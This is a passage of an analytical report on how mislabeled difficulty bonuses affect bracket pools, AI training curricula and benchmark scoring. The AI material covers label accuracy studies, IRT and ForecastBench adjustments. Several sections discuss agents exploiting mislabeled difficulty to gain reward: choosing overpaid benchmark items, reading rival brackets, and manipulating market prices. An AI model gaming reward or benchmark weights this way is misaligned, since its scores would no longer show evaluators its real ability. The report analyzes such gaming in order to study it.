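| Vanderbilt (5) – McNeese State (12) | Vanderbilt by 11.5 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| St. John's (5) – Northern Iowa (12) | St. John's by 11.5 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| North Carolina (6) – VCU (11) | North Carolina by 2.5 | 41% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
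| Villanova (8) – Utah State (9) | Utah State by 2.5 | 59% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Clemson (8) – Iowa (9) | Iowa by 2.5 | 59% | 0.41 | 0.66 |

A contestant who reads the odds picks the more valuable team in each row and expects 5.24 points. Always picking the better seed gives 4.67. A contestant who trusts the calibrated bonus would treat the 5–12 and 6–11 games as ties. Tossing a coin for those games and picking the two 9 seeds gives 4.25.

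Reading the odds therefore adds 12% compared with following the seeds and 23% compared with tossing coins. The gain over following the seeds stays between 0.5 and 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 10 or 13 instead of 11. But these are only seven of the 32 first-round games, and three drew attention because the seeds and the odds disagreed, so the percentage gain over a whole round is probably smaller.

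The North Carolina game is the closest match to a "hard" task that is easier than its label. VCU, an 11 seed, had a 41% chance of winning, compared with 39% for 11 seeds historically, so the label was only slightly wrong and picking VCU adds 0.07 points. Most of the advantage over following the seeds comes from the two 9 seeds. Picking them gives no advantage over someone who knows the historical records, because those records already make the 9 seed the better pick under any positive bonus.

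Almost all of the advantage over the coin-tosser comes from turning the bonus down. The spreads implied that the four 12 seeds had an average chance of about 18% of winning, roughly half the historical rate. The factor would have had to be about 0.49 to make them as attractive as the 5 seeds. A bookmaker quoted by the Associated Press said the gap between top teams and the rest had widened since players could earn money from their name, image and likeness. If so, the bonus was miscalibrated because the records behind it were out of date.

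Being right about the odds doesn't guarantee a good result in any one tournament. High Point beat Wisconsin, so a contestant who followed the odds would have missed an upset worth 1.84 points. According to WalterPicks, which offers a tool for filling out brackets, 14.9% of brackets picked High Point. This is closer to the 19% implied by the spread than to the 35% from historical records, which suggests that many contestants already use more information than the seeds.

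There is also good evidence for the seeds. The Associated Press noted that Utah State and Iowa were the only weaker seeds that bookmakers favored in the first round. The seeds and the odds therefore agreed on the likelier winner in 30 of the 32 games, and both exceptions were in the pairing where the committee sees the teams as nearly equal. If a pool gives the same points for any correct first-round pick, someone who consults the odds has little advantage over someone who follows the seeds. With an upset bonus, the size of each team's chance of winning also matters, and teams with the same seed differ most in that respect.

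Kaplan and Garstka's results fit this distinction, although their sample is small. They tested several forecasting models on 188 games from the 1998 and 1999 tournaments and a smaller competition, the National Invitational Tournament. Picks based on betting odds were right in 110 games and picks based on seeds in 106, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They then tried a real pool, run by a mathematics professor, in which correctly picking a 12 seed earned 6.5 times as many points as correctly picking a 1 seed in the same round. They used three models, based on odds, expert ratings or regular-season results, to make an entry for each of the two years, and five of the six entries beat the seeds. The exception was the odds model in 1998, which scored 213,285 points against 233,702 for the seeds, although its expected score was 514,516. The model estimated each team's strength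 from spreads published just before the tournament, so it probably overrated teams with weak first opponents in later rounds, even if the odds for their first games were good.

### Errors in the seeds and in the odds

Larger studies have looked for consistent errors by the committee. *Evidence of bias in NCAA tournament selection and seeding* (2010) used data on 910 teams from 1999 to 2008. (The NCAA, or National Collegiate Athletic Association, runs the tournament.) The study found that the committee favored teams from the major conferences, the leagues with the best-known colleges, over teams from mid-major conferences. It also found that the committee favored teams with a link to one of its members.

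The NCAA disputed this. Greg Shaheen, one of its senior officials, told Sports Illustrated's *Study* (2010) that the finding about which teams got into the tournament concerned only about 3% of the selections studied. He also said that the researchers had ignored the seeding rules. If those rules can move a team up or down, a seed is not purely an estimate of strength.

*Over-Valued And Under-Dogged* (Lackritz, Reinig and Horowitz, 2013) examined 819 games from 2000 to 2012 and found seeding errors in both directions. Mid-major teams with good seeds did worse than their seeds predicted, while those with poor seeds did better. Poor seeds were nearly twice as common, so the errors put mid-major teams at a disadvantage overall. The betting market appeared to correct for this. According to a summary of the study, the betting line moved by more than one point on average when a major team faced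 a mid-major team with a weaker seed. With the bell curve above, one point changes the chance of winning a close game by about 4 percentage points. This small edge is enough to break a tie under a calibrated bonus.

The evidence for bias depends on how researchers measure a team's strength. Paul and Wilson (2015), in *Political Correctness, Selection Bias, and the NCAA Basketball Tournament*, found apparent bias in the choice of teams when they used a ranking that counts only wins and losses, but not when they used a rating that includes the margin of victory. Prescott looked for individual teams that the committee consistently overrates or underrates and found none.

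Even an unbiased committee may have little reason to seed teams precisely. Inside Science reports on researchers who found that the seeds give too little weight to recent form. They suggested that the committee may lack an incentive to be completely accurate, because upsets help make the tournament popular.

The odds have errors too. A betting market is efficient if its prices reflect all available information, which leaves no reliable way to profit. *March Madness?*, a study of winning and losing streaks, found that the committee underreacts to a team's momentum while the betting market accounts for it. But Douglas's *Committee Bias and Market Inefficiency, Evidence from the NCAA Men's Basketball Tournament* found from a decade of point spreads that the market removes only some of the committee's biases, which seems to leave profitable bets.

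The market may also copy some of the committee's mistakes. *Seeds, spreads, and synchronicity in the Big Dance betting market* (2010) concluded that betting lines largely confirm the committee's judgment but also contain a meaningful amount of other information. Kaplan and Garstka found that the odds and the seeds produced the same pick in 156 of 188 games, and suggested that bettors may rely heavily on the seeds. Comparing seeds with odds will miss any error they share, so it may understate how wrong the seeds are.

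### Scoring points and winning pools

The calculations so far maximize expected points, but a pool usually rewards only the top few entries. Robison points out that winning by one point is as good as winning by 10,000. In a pool of 10 to 100 people, a pick that almost never succeeds is a bad choice whatever its bonus, because the contestant will almost certainly not collect the bonus. He therefore left out any outcome with less than a 1.5% chance when setting his bonuses.

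Other people's picks matter as well. theScore gives the example of Duke, with an implied 23.8% chance of winning the 2026 title, and Arizona, with 20.4%. In standard scoring, where the champion is worth 32 points, picking Duke earns 7.6 expected points and picking Arizona earns 6.5. But suppose 8 entries in a pool of 20 have Duke and only 3 have Arizona. If the right champion decides the pool and everyone who picked it is equally likely to win, a Duke entry has a 3.0% chance of winning the pool (0.238/8) and an Arizona entry has a 6.8% chance (0.204/3).

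*Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools* models football and basketball pools, taking other contestants' behavior into account. Its strategies for maximizing expected return do much better than strategies for maximizing expected score, and in large pools a contestant can benefit from picking upsets just to differ from the other entries. A contestant may therefore choose weaker teams even without an upset bonus, so it is hard to tell from a bracket alone whether someone is exploiting a bonus or trying to be different.

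PoolGenius, which sells bracket advice, provides some evidence that bonuses help informed contestants. According to its *Bracket Scoring Systems*, customers reported winning a prize 2.9 times as often as expected in pools with standard scoring, and 3.8 times as often in a group that includes pools with upset bonuses. This difference is consistent with bonuses making better information more valuable. But customers reported the figures themselves, PoolGenius has a product to sell, and the two groups of pools may differ in other ways.

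### Bracket contests for AI agents

In 2026, at least two bracket contests accepted only AI agents. One of them, the Agent Bracket League, used a large upset bonus. According to ClawHub's *Bracket Oracle*, a page for a tool that fills out brackets, the league scored each correct pick by multiplying four numbers: the weight of the round, the size of the upset, a discount for picks that many other entrants made, and a measure of how efficiently the agent had assigned its confidence.

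According to Product Hunt's *Agent vs Agent NCAA Tournament*, correctly picking a 12 seed that nobody else chose was worth 150 times as much as correctly picking a popular 1 seed. If the 5 seed in the same game was worth as little as the popular 1 seed, an agent maximizing its expected score should have picked the 12 seed whenever its chance of winning was above 1/151, or about 0.7%. Agents submitted their brackets to an open GitHub repository, so a late entrant could probably have read the earlier brackets and looked for upsets that nobody had chosen.

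The other contest, BracketMadness.AI, had agents register and submit 63 picks through an API. Its creator said in a *Show HN* discussion that the prize was "bragging rights". One commenter suggested adding a bracket that always picks the better seed and another that picks at random. These brackets would have helped show whether the agents gained anything from their extra information, but neither contest appears to have published results.

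Chatbots have also filled out brackets for ordinary pools, and they don't seem to prefer upsets by default. In *March Madness III* (2026), an article from San Diego State University, all the AI platforms made safe picks. A commenter on BracketMadness.AI described a child's science project in which the models picked only favorites until someone told them that "upsets happen".

In Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket* (2026), Claude picked Akron to upset Texas Tech, and ChatGPT expected an upset by VCU. Based on the table above, VCU is a good pick under the calibrated bonus and Akron is a poor one. But the Axios brackets were entered in ESPN's contest, which doesn't use that bonus, so they can't show whether a chatbot would respond to it.

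An agent could exploit the bonus in an upset pool by looking up the betting odds, because its information only has to be better than the seeds. It would not need to be an exceptional forecaster or outperform the betting market. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading AI models searched for information and forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. None made more accurate probability forecasts than the market, and all four lost money on bets that went against it.

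## How accurate are the difficulty labels used to train AI models?

Researchers can check a training task's difficulty label by having a model attempt the task many times and counting the successes. The labels come mainly from human ratings, ratings by a language model, another model's pass rate, or the trained model's own pass rate. Researchers have measured the errors in all four directly, but none of their studies attached a bonus to the labels, so the figures below for what an agent could gain from the errors are calculations.

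### Human ratings

A human rating records how hard experts expect a task to be, or how hard people found it. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, which introduced the AdaRFT training method, tested the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of contest problems. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters attempted each problem 128 times. Its average success rate fell from 86.0% on level 1 to 52.7% on level 5, so the levels do reflect, on average, how hard the problems were for the model.

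For individual problems, though, the levels are a poor guide to difficulty. Their correlation with the success rate was −0.34, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring the correlation shows that the levels account for about 12% of the variation in success rates. An agent exploits the other 88% when it picks the easier tasks within a label.

Expert ratings of university-level questions have similar weaknesses. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) had three researchers in quantum science rate 769 course questions from 1 (trivial) to 5 (challenging), and used the median rating. Language models' accuracy fell only moderately as the level rose, and the difference between levels 2 and 3 was not statistically significant. A bonus for level 3 might therefore reward no extra difficulty. Some questions were also harder for the models than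 their ratings suggested. On one question rated level 2, the models were right only 29.2% of the time, partly because they skipped a step in checking a definition.

### Questions that people miss and models solve

Exam boards can measure a question's difficulty by trying it on real candidates instead of relying on expert opinion. This gives accurate labels for people, but not necessarily for models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models answer about 4,200 questions whose difficulty for students was already known. The questions came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), Cambridge tests of English reading, and the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty for models based on which of the 21 got it right.

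The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.39 for SAT mathematics, about 0.3 for the two language tests, and only 0.13 for the medical exam. Among the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were easy enough for at least nine in ten models to answer correctly, compared with 32.2% for SAT mathematics. The opposite error was rare, as no more than 1.3% of the questions that people found easiest in any exam were too hard for most of the models.

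When the human labels on these exams are wrong, they therefore usually overstate how hard a question is for models, which lets agents earn bonuses on easy questions. The correlation on the medical exam is low partly because the exam was easy for the models. Nearly all of them could answer three quarters of its questions, so there were few differences in difficulty to rank.

The match is closer on harder material. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word, such as *advocaat*, which can mean a lawyer, a drink or a football coach with that surname. Three people attempted every puzzle. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded, with puzzles grouped by how many people solved them. The last row shows the break-even bonus for puzzles nobody solved, compared with those everybody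 solved.

| People who solved it | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| Break-even bonus | | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.31 |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people solved, so the human label is informative. But the right bonus depends heavily on the model. If a designer had set the bonus at 1.51 to suit GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and kept it for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), the newer model would earn an average of 1.82 on the puzzles that nobody solved and 0.95 on the ones that everybody solved.

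Three answers per puzzle are also a small sample. People answered correctly 54% of the time overall, so if every puzzle had been equally hard, all three answers would still have been wrong on about 19 of the 200 by chance. Some of the 43 puzzles that nobody solved were probably not especially hard for people.

### Ratings by a language model

The AdaRFT study used GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, on the same five-level scale as MATH, as a cheaper substitute for pass rates. The ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with the mathematics model's success rate, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation, slightly less than the human-assigned levels did.

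GPT-4o was bad at judging the difficulty of programming problems. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had it sort 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode into easy, medium and hard. It agreed with LeetCode's labels 37.75% of the time. Of the 385 problems that LeetCode labels hard, GPT-4o rated 321 (83%) as easy and only 21 as hard.

A simpler statistical model agreed with LeetCode's labels 86% of the time, but the comparison with GPT-4o favored it because the researchers gave only the simpler model the limits on input size and the share of users' submissions that pass. This pass rate is itself a measure of difficulty. LeetCode's labels also describe difficulty for human programmers, so the result doesn't show how hard the problems were for GPT-4o or any other model.

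Language models can overrate difficulty as well as underrate it. GPT-5-chat rated the quantum questions as harder than Minami and colleagues' experts did. When Tabib and Deedar had GPT-4o write 385 new "hard" problems and then rate them, it rated 384 of them as medium. A designer therefore can't correct such ratings by moving them all up or down a level.

Only overrating gives an agent a bonus to exploit. Underrating a hard problem just leaves the agent with little reason to attempt it.

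Newer models rate difficulty somewhat better, at least on medical exams. In the exam study, Li and colleagues gave each model the questions with their answers and asked how hard students would find them. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 0.44. Asking a model to imagine being a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, but averaging its ratings across these roles raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47.

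Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, tested more recent models on USMLE questions and on the US certifying exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the candidates' results, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.39 and 0.42. The winning entry in a 2024 contest to predict USMLE difficulty reached about 0.25.

These models also rarely rated a question as very hard. The researchers asked for percentiles, so accurate ratings would average about 50. On the physician assistant exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 12 and never went above 58. A scheme that used these ratings and gave a bonus only for questions rated at the 80th percentile or above would never give one.

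Xiong and colleagues tried to improve the ratings with a rubric that Claude Opus 5 wrote after analyzing several hundred questions of known difficulty. With the rubric, the models spread their ratings more widely, which improved the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions less accurately on both exams.

For training, it matters more whether a model's difficulty ratings predict its own errors. In the exam study, Li and colleagues compared questions that a model got wrong with questions that it got right. On average, models rated the question they got wrong as harder 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time. However, the models were rating difficulty for students, and they might do better if asked about their own chances of success. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, most models predicted their own success better than random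 guessing would.

Even weak difficulty ratings can help order training tasks. AdaRFT sets a target difficulty and trains the model on the problems whose labels are closest to it. The target rises when the model solves more than half of a batch and falls when it solves fewer. On a scale from 0 to 100, a batch with 70% correct raises the target by 19 points. The AdaRFT study trained a small mathematics model this way, once with GPT-4o's ratings and once with pass rates. Both versions beat ordinary training, and the one using pass rates did best.

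This feedback explains why inaccurate labels can be good enough for a curriculum. If all the labels are too high, the model succeeds too often, and the target rises until the problems are suitably hard. According to the study, moving the target achieves the same result as measuring the problems again. That is true when every label is wrong by the same amount, but the target cannot separate problems of different difficulty that share a label. A fixed bonus has no such feedback, so it doesn't correct even a uniform error.

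### Another model's pass rate

A pass rate is measured rather than judged, but it reflects how hard a problem is for the model that attempted it. The AdaRFT study used one model's pass rates to train two others. It measured them with a model of middling ability because a very strong model would solve nearly every problem and a very weak one almost none. Either would give most problems about the same label.

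Many training runs can share one set of labels, but models differ in what they find hard, as the *MagicBeanStalk* results showed. To test how this affects training, *AdaCuRL* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems that combine text and images. Ordering the problems by the pass rates of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model gave worse results than ordering them by the smaller model's own pass rates.

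### The trained model's own pass rate

The trained model's own pass rate is a direct estimate of actual difficulty, provided that the answer key is right. Its main weaknesses are chance and age. If the true success probability is p and the model makes n independent attempts, the typical size of the random error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the standard error of its measured solve rate over eight attempts is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. About one time in 14, the model will solve the problem at most once or at least seven times, so the problem will look very hard or very easy.

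| Attempts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Halving the error in an estimated success rate takes four times as many attempts. Training schemes often use so few attempts that the error puts many problems in the wrong difficulty category. In their GSM8K experiments, Li and colleagues labeled a problem medium if the model solved it in three to five of eight attempts. A problem that the model has exactly a 50% chance of solving on each attempt gets that label only 71% of the time.

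*AdaCuRL* compared difficulty labels based on five attempts at each problem with labels based on 100 attempts at the same problems. It sorted problems into hard (0–1 correct answers out of five), medium (2–3) and easy (4–5). The two labels matched for 72% of the hard group, 64% of the easy group and only 53% of the medium group, where a problem can be either easier or harder than its label.

The AdaRFT study gives a more optimistic figure. A pass rate from 64 attempts was within 0.05 of the pass rate from 128 attempts more than 90% of the time. But the 64 attempts were part of the 128, so the two rates agree more closely than rates from separate attempts would. The 90% figure also covers very easy and very hard problems, for which random error is small. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, a pass rate from 64 attempts is within 0.05 of that rate only about 60% of the time.

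### How labels go out of date

The most detailed evidence on stale labels is an October 2026 tracking study by Li and colleagues. They trained a small language model for one pass through the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, using GRPO with no curriculum. At 14 points, from before the first training step to after the last, they had the model attempt 1,495 of these problems 32 times each. This subset had the same mix of difficulties as the full set.

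The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. The problems stayed in largely the same order (rank correlation 0.81), but of the 270 that started in the medium band, with pass rates from 0.375 to 0.625, only 56 (20.7%) were there at the end. The final band had 160 problems, 104 of which had started outside it.

The difficulty order can hold while the band empties because the band is a fixed range of pass rates and most problems move through it in the same direction. In the same way, children in a class may keep roughly the same height order for years, but those between 130 and 135 cm tall will soon be different children. A bonus for the hardest fifth of tasks would therefore stay accurate for longer than a bonus for tasks with a pass rate below 0.2. However, a ranking doesn't give a task's chance of success, which a designer needs to calculate the break-even bonus.

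Some of the turnover is measurement error. Even if no problem's true success rate had changed, a second measurement with 32 attempts would put only about two thirds of the medium problems back in the band, assuming the true rates were evenly spread. The actual share after 100 training steps was 58.5%, so much of the early turnover may be due to chance. The final share, 20.7%, is far too low for chance alone to explain.

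The study also reports that 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, getting easier and then harder or the reverse. The researchers counted only changes of at least 0.125 in the pass rate, but for a problem with p = 0.5, that equals the standard error of the difference between two such measurements, so chance alone would produce many reversals. When they counted only changes of at least 0.25, the share fell to 5%.

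In one run, Li and colleagues trained the model on problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. At six points, they measured its success on the next 500 problems. The results show which labels went furthest out of date.

| Training step | Success rate according to the labels | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 2,500 | 85% | 94% |
| 3,500 | 75% | 84% |
| 4,500 | 61% | 73% |
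| 5,500 | 40% | 56% |
| 6,500 | 14% | 15% |

The labels were least accurate for moderately hard problems and nearly right for the easiest and hardest ones. If a designer had used the old labels to set break-even rewards, attempts at the problems after step 5,500 would earn 40% more than intended on average, and attempts at the problems after step 6,500 would earn 14% more.

Despite these errors, the fixed order did slightly better than ordinary training in each of three runs. The researchers picked the best test score from each run afterwards, which somewhat inflates the scores for both methods. Outdated labels could do little harm here because they affected only the order of the problems, and training still included every problem.

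### Re-estimating labels and calibrating them to the learner

Measuring difficulty again during training keeps the labels current, but the evidence that this improves the final model is modest. Two of the schemes that Li and colleagues tested re-estimated each problem's difficulty from eight new attempts when it came up. The scheme that moved on to moderately hard problems beat the fixed order by only 0.7 percentage points, and the one that stayed with medium problems did worse than the fixed order. Up-to-date labels were therefore not enough without a good choice of difficulty. The comparison isn't exact, because the scheme that did better had fewer problems to train on.

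Re-estimation also wastes some computation. The system can assign a problem to a difficulty band only after the model has attempted it, and it then ignores attempts at problems outside the current band. With only eight attempts per problem, the system will wrongly ignore some suitable problems.

*AdaCuRL* measures difficulty again only after a full round of training. After the first round, the easiest group in one set of about 49,000 geometry questions had grown from 3,880 questions to 9,968. The method then drops problems that have become too easy and trains on a new selection. This second round raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematical benchmarks from 43.8 to 45.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 49.9 to 50.9. Some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the new labels.

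The method first estimates difficulty roughly, from five attempts at each of about 100,000 problems, and then makes 100 attempts at each of the 10,000 it selects. This takes about 1.5 million attempts, compared with 10 million if it made 100 attempts at every problem.

Producing difficulty labels can take more computation than the training they are meant to speed up. The AdaRFT study reports that its method cuts training time by up to half, but this doesn't include the computation needed to produce the labels. Labeling one of its 10,000-problem training sets with 128 attempts per problem takes 1.28 million attempts. Training lasted about 100 steps with 1,024 problems per step, which is about 100,000 attempts if the model tried each problem once per step, though each training attempt also requires computation to update the model. Reusing the labels for many training runs reduces the labeling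 computation per run, but the labels are then less specific to each model.

*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calibrates difficulty labels to the learner using a series of models ordered from weakest to strongest. It keeps a problem only if every model below a certain level fails it and every model at or above that level solves it. It calls these transitional problems and labels each with the level at which models begin to solve it. This rule removes many problems that a weak model solved by luck. The learner trains first on problems one level above its own, then moves up one level at a time.

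One experiment used a family of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained the smallest. Training it on GSM8K's transitional problems in rising order of difficulty gave better results than training it on the whole set in random order. It also worked better than ordering the problems by their length, by the number of steps in the solution, or by how many of the models solved them.

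Inamdar and colleagues also tested the method on chess puzzles, using a model that can imitate human players of different strengths. Rising order again worked best, ahead of an order based on human difficulty ratings. When they trained the model at a given strength on puzzles from a single level, puzzles from the next level up almost always helped it most with problems at that level.

Much of the benefit in chess came from the choice of puzzles rather than their order. Transitional puzzles in random order, or with the hardest first, also beat every method that didn't use them. This fits Mordig and colleagues' finding that easy-to-hard order alone has no consistent advantage.

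The method requires running every model in the series on every problem, and it discards problems that don't fit the pattern. To reduce this work, Inamdar and colleagues found the transitional problems in GSM8K and then looked for problems with similar text in a much larger set. Training on these in order of increasing difficulty still worked better than training in random order, but the labels in the larger set were based only on similarity to other problems, and no model had attempted the problems being labeled.

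## What happens when a benchmark gives extra credit for hard items?

A benchmark can weight scores by difficulty in several ways. The simplest is to give each tier a fixed weight, such as one point for an easy item and three for a hard one. A benchmark built from paid work can weight each job by its price. Hacking contests often cut the points for a task as more teams solve it, and some forecasting benchmarks use results or market prices to estimate how hard each question was. Tier weights and job prices stay fixed, while the other two methods use new information.

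There is direct evidence on how difficulty weights affect rankings, but the evidence that entrants manipulate these weights comes mostly from human hacking teams, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

### How a few wrong labels change a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and the 20 labeled "hard" count triple. Five of those 20 are mislabeled and are actually easy. Two models answer every item.

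| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 80 items labeled "easy" | 64 | 62 |
| Solved, of 15 truly hard items | 8 | 6 |
| Solved, of 5 easy items labeled "hard" | 1 | 4 |
| Score without weights | 73 | 72 |
| Score with triple weight and correct labels | 89 | 84 |
| Score with triple weight and the wrong labels | 91 | 92 |

Model A solves more items overall and more of the truly hard ones, but model B gets the higher score. Each mislabeled item gives two extra points, and B solves three more of them than A, which moves the gap six points in B's favor. In general, the gap moves by (w − 1) × d, where w is the weight of a "hard" item and d is how many more mislabeled items one model solves than the other. If both solve the same number, the errors raise both scores equally and the ranking stays the same. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when the mislabeled items share a topic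 or format that suits one model.

Model B did nothing to cause this, since both models had to answer every item. If entrants can choose their items and have time for only a few, an agent can also seek out mislabeled items. Model B earns an average of 2.4 points per attempt on the mislabeled items, 1.2 on the truly hard ones and about 0.8 on the rest, so it should start with the mislabeled items if it can recognize them. Choosing gives it no advantage if it has time to attempt every item and failure carries no penalty.

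### Labels that did not track difficulty

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The difficulty labels were based on the number of reasoning steps each question required, with 160 questions labelled easy, 182 medium and 64 hard. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored higher on the hard questions (90.6%) than on the easy ones (79.4%).

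Averaging Pall's figures across the models gives 80.1% on easy questions, 80.2% on medium and 80.1% on hard. The break-even bonus for a "hard" question was therefore zero for the average model. Pall suggests this is because the hard questions usually involved several regulations but stated their cues openly, while the medium ones often depended on a single qualifying clause.

Counting the hard questions triple would not have changed the first eight places. LLaMA-3.3-70B, which answered 24 fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have taken first place from it only with a weight above seven. Uninformative labels can therefore do little harm at moderate weights, but some benchmarks use steep ones, such as InfraBench, where the range is eleven to one.

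Triple weight would also have moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from tenth place to last, because it would have magnified errors in marking. Pall's main scoring method compares each answer with a reference text, and it marked many of this model's answers wrong. When a different AI model judged whether the answers were right in substance, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 94.8%. Pall attributes the model's apparent decline on harder questions to the scoring method.

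### The case for weighting

An unweighted average can hide progress on hard items. Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy items and 10 hard ones. An old model solves 88 easy items and one hard one, and a new model solves 84 easy items and five hard ones. Both score 89. If each hard item counts triple, the old model scores 91 and the new model scores 99.

Many items also can't be used to tell which model is better. All twelve of Pall's models solved 143 of the questions and none solved another five, so these 148 questions (36.5%) couldn't separate any two models. Another 134 questions, each solved by four to nine models, accounted for 69% of all the differences between pairs of models.

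There is a case for giving more weight to the items that separate models, which are not usually the hardest. An item that k of the twelve models solve separates k × (12 − k) pairs of models. That is 36 pairs when half the models solve it but only 11 when one does. A weight that keeps rising with difficulty gives the most influence to items that one model may have solved by luck. Publishing accuracy separately for each difficulty tier would show progress on hard items without weights, though it would still depend on the difficulty labels.

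### Job prices as weights

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives credit in dollars. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, it contains over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with real payouts of up to $32,000 each and more than $1 million in total. Some are coding jobs, and others are management jobs that require choosing the best of several technical proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, and earned about $403,000.

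The payouts come from a market for human work, and a model taking the test cannot change them. A model that attempts every job also gains nothing by choosing among them. Mislabeled difficulty can still distort the ranking, because the weights are very uneven. The average job is worth roughly $700, while the largest is worth about 45 times as much and makes up about 3% of the total. If that job happens to be easy for one model, solving it raises the model's score as much as solving dozens of average jobs.

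Whether a well-paid easy job is mislabeled depends on what the score is for, since a price can reflect urgency or a client's budget as well as difficulty. The job should count in full if the score measures how much paid work a model can do, but not if it measures ability. No one appears to have reported a model exploiting SWE-Lancer's prices. An agent that picked its own jobs on a real marketplace could seek out overpaid ones, and its earnings would then partly reflect its skill at finding them.

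### Estimating difficulty from everyone's results

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the designer's judgment with data. It takes the full table of who solved what and estimates an ability for each entrant and a difficulty for each item at the same time. In the simplest version, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. If both weak and strong models solve an item labeled "hard", its estimated difficulty will be low, which corrects the label.

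Item response theory accounts for difficulty without adding a bonus for hard items. When everyone answers the same items, its simplest version ranks entrants by how many they got right. Difficulty affects the ranking when entrants answer different items, because seven correct answers out of ten show more ability if the ten were hard. A common extension also estimates how sharply each item separates strong entrants from weak ones, and gives the sharper items more weight.

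Forecasting scores need to account for question difficulty because people often choose which events to forecast. *An IRT forecasting model*, which adapts item response theory to probability forecasts, notes that an ordinary average score depends on that choice. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found the same problem on an online platform, where forecasters could get better scores just by picking easier questions. To correct for this, it compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

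Agents can also choose when to answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the outcome. The paper's forecasting benchmark therefore excludes forecasts from the last three hours and uses market prices to gauge how predictable each event was at the time.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with one another and with superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. Scoring starts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

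The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and most models have answered others. The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − γ + γ̄

Here γ is the question's difficulty and γ̄ is a reference average. For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the market price implied a 40% chance of an event, and the event happened, so γ is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has a raw score of 0.25, which is 0.11 better than the market. On another question, the market price implied 95%, a forecaster said 90%, and the event happened. That forecaster's raw score is 0.01, slightly worse than the market's 0.0025. The adjustment gives more credit for the first forecast,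 even though the second has a better raw score.

For dataset questions, a statistical model separates each result into the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, much as item response theory does. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis on a forecasting forum, reports that in the organizers' simulations, the full adjustment's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

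Entrants have little control over the difficulty estimates. Dominus checked 2,987 market questions over five days and found that none of their estimates on the main leaderboard changed as new results came in. An entrant could in theory make a question look hard by pushing the market price in the wrong direction just before the due date, but there is no report of anyone doing so. Results do affect the estimates for dataset questions, but an entry that did badly on every question would mostly lower its own skill estimate, so a manipulator would need extra entries that fail on selected questions.

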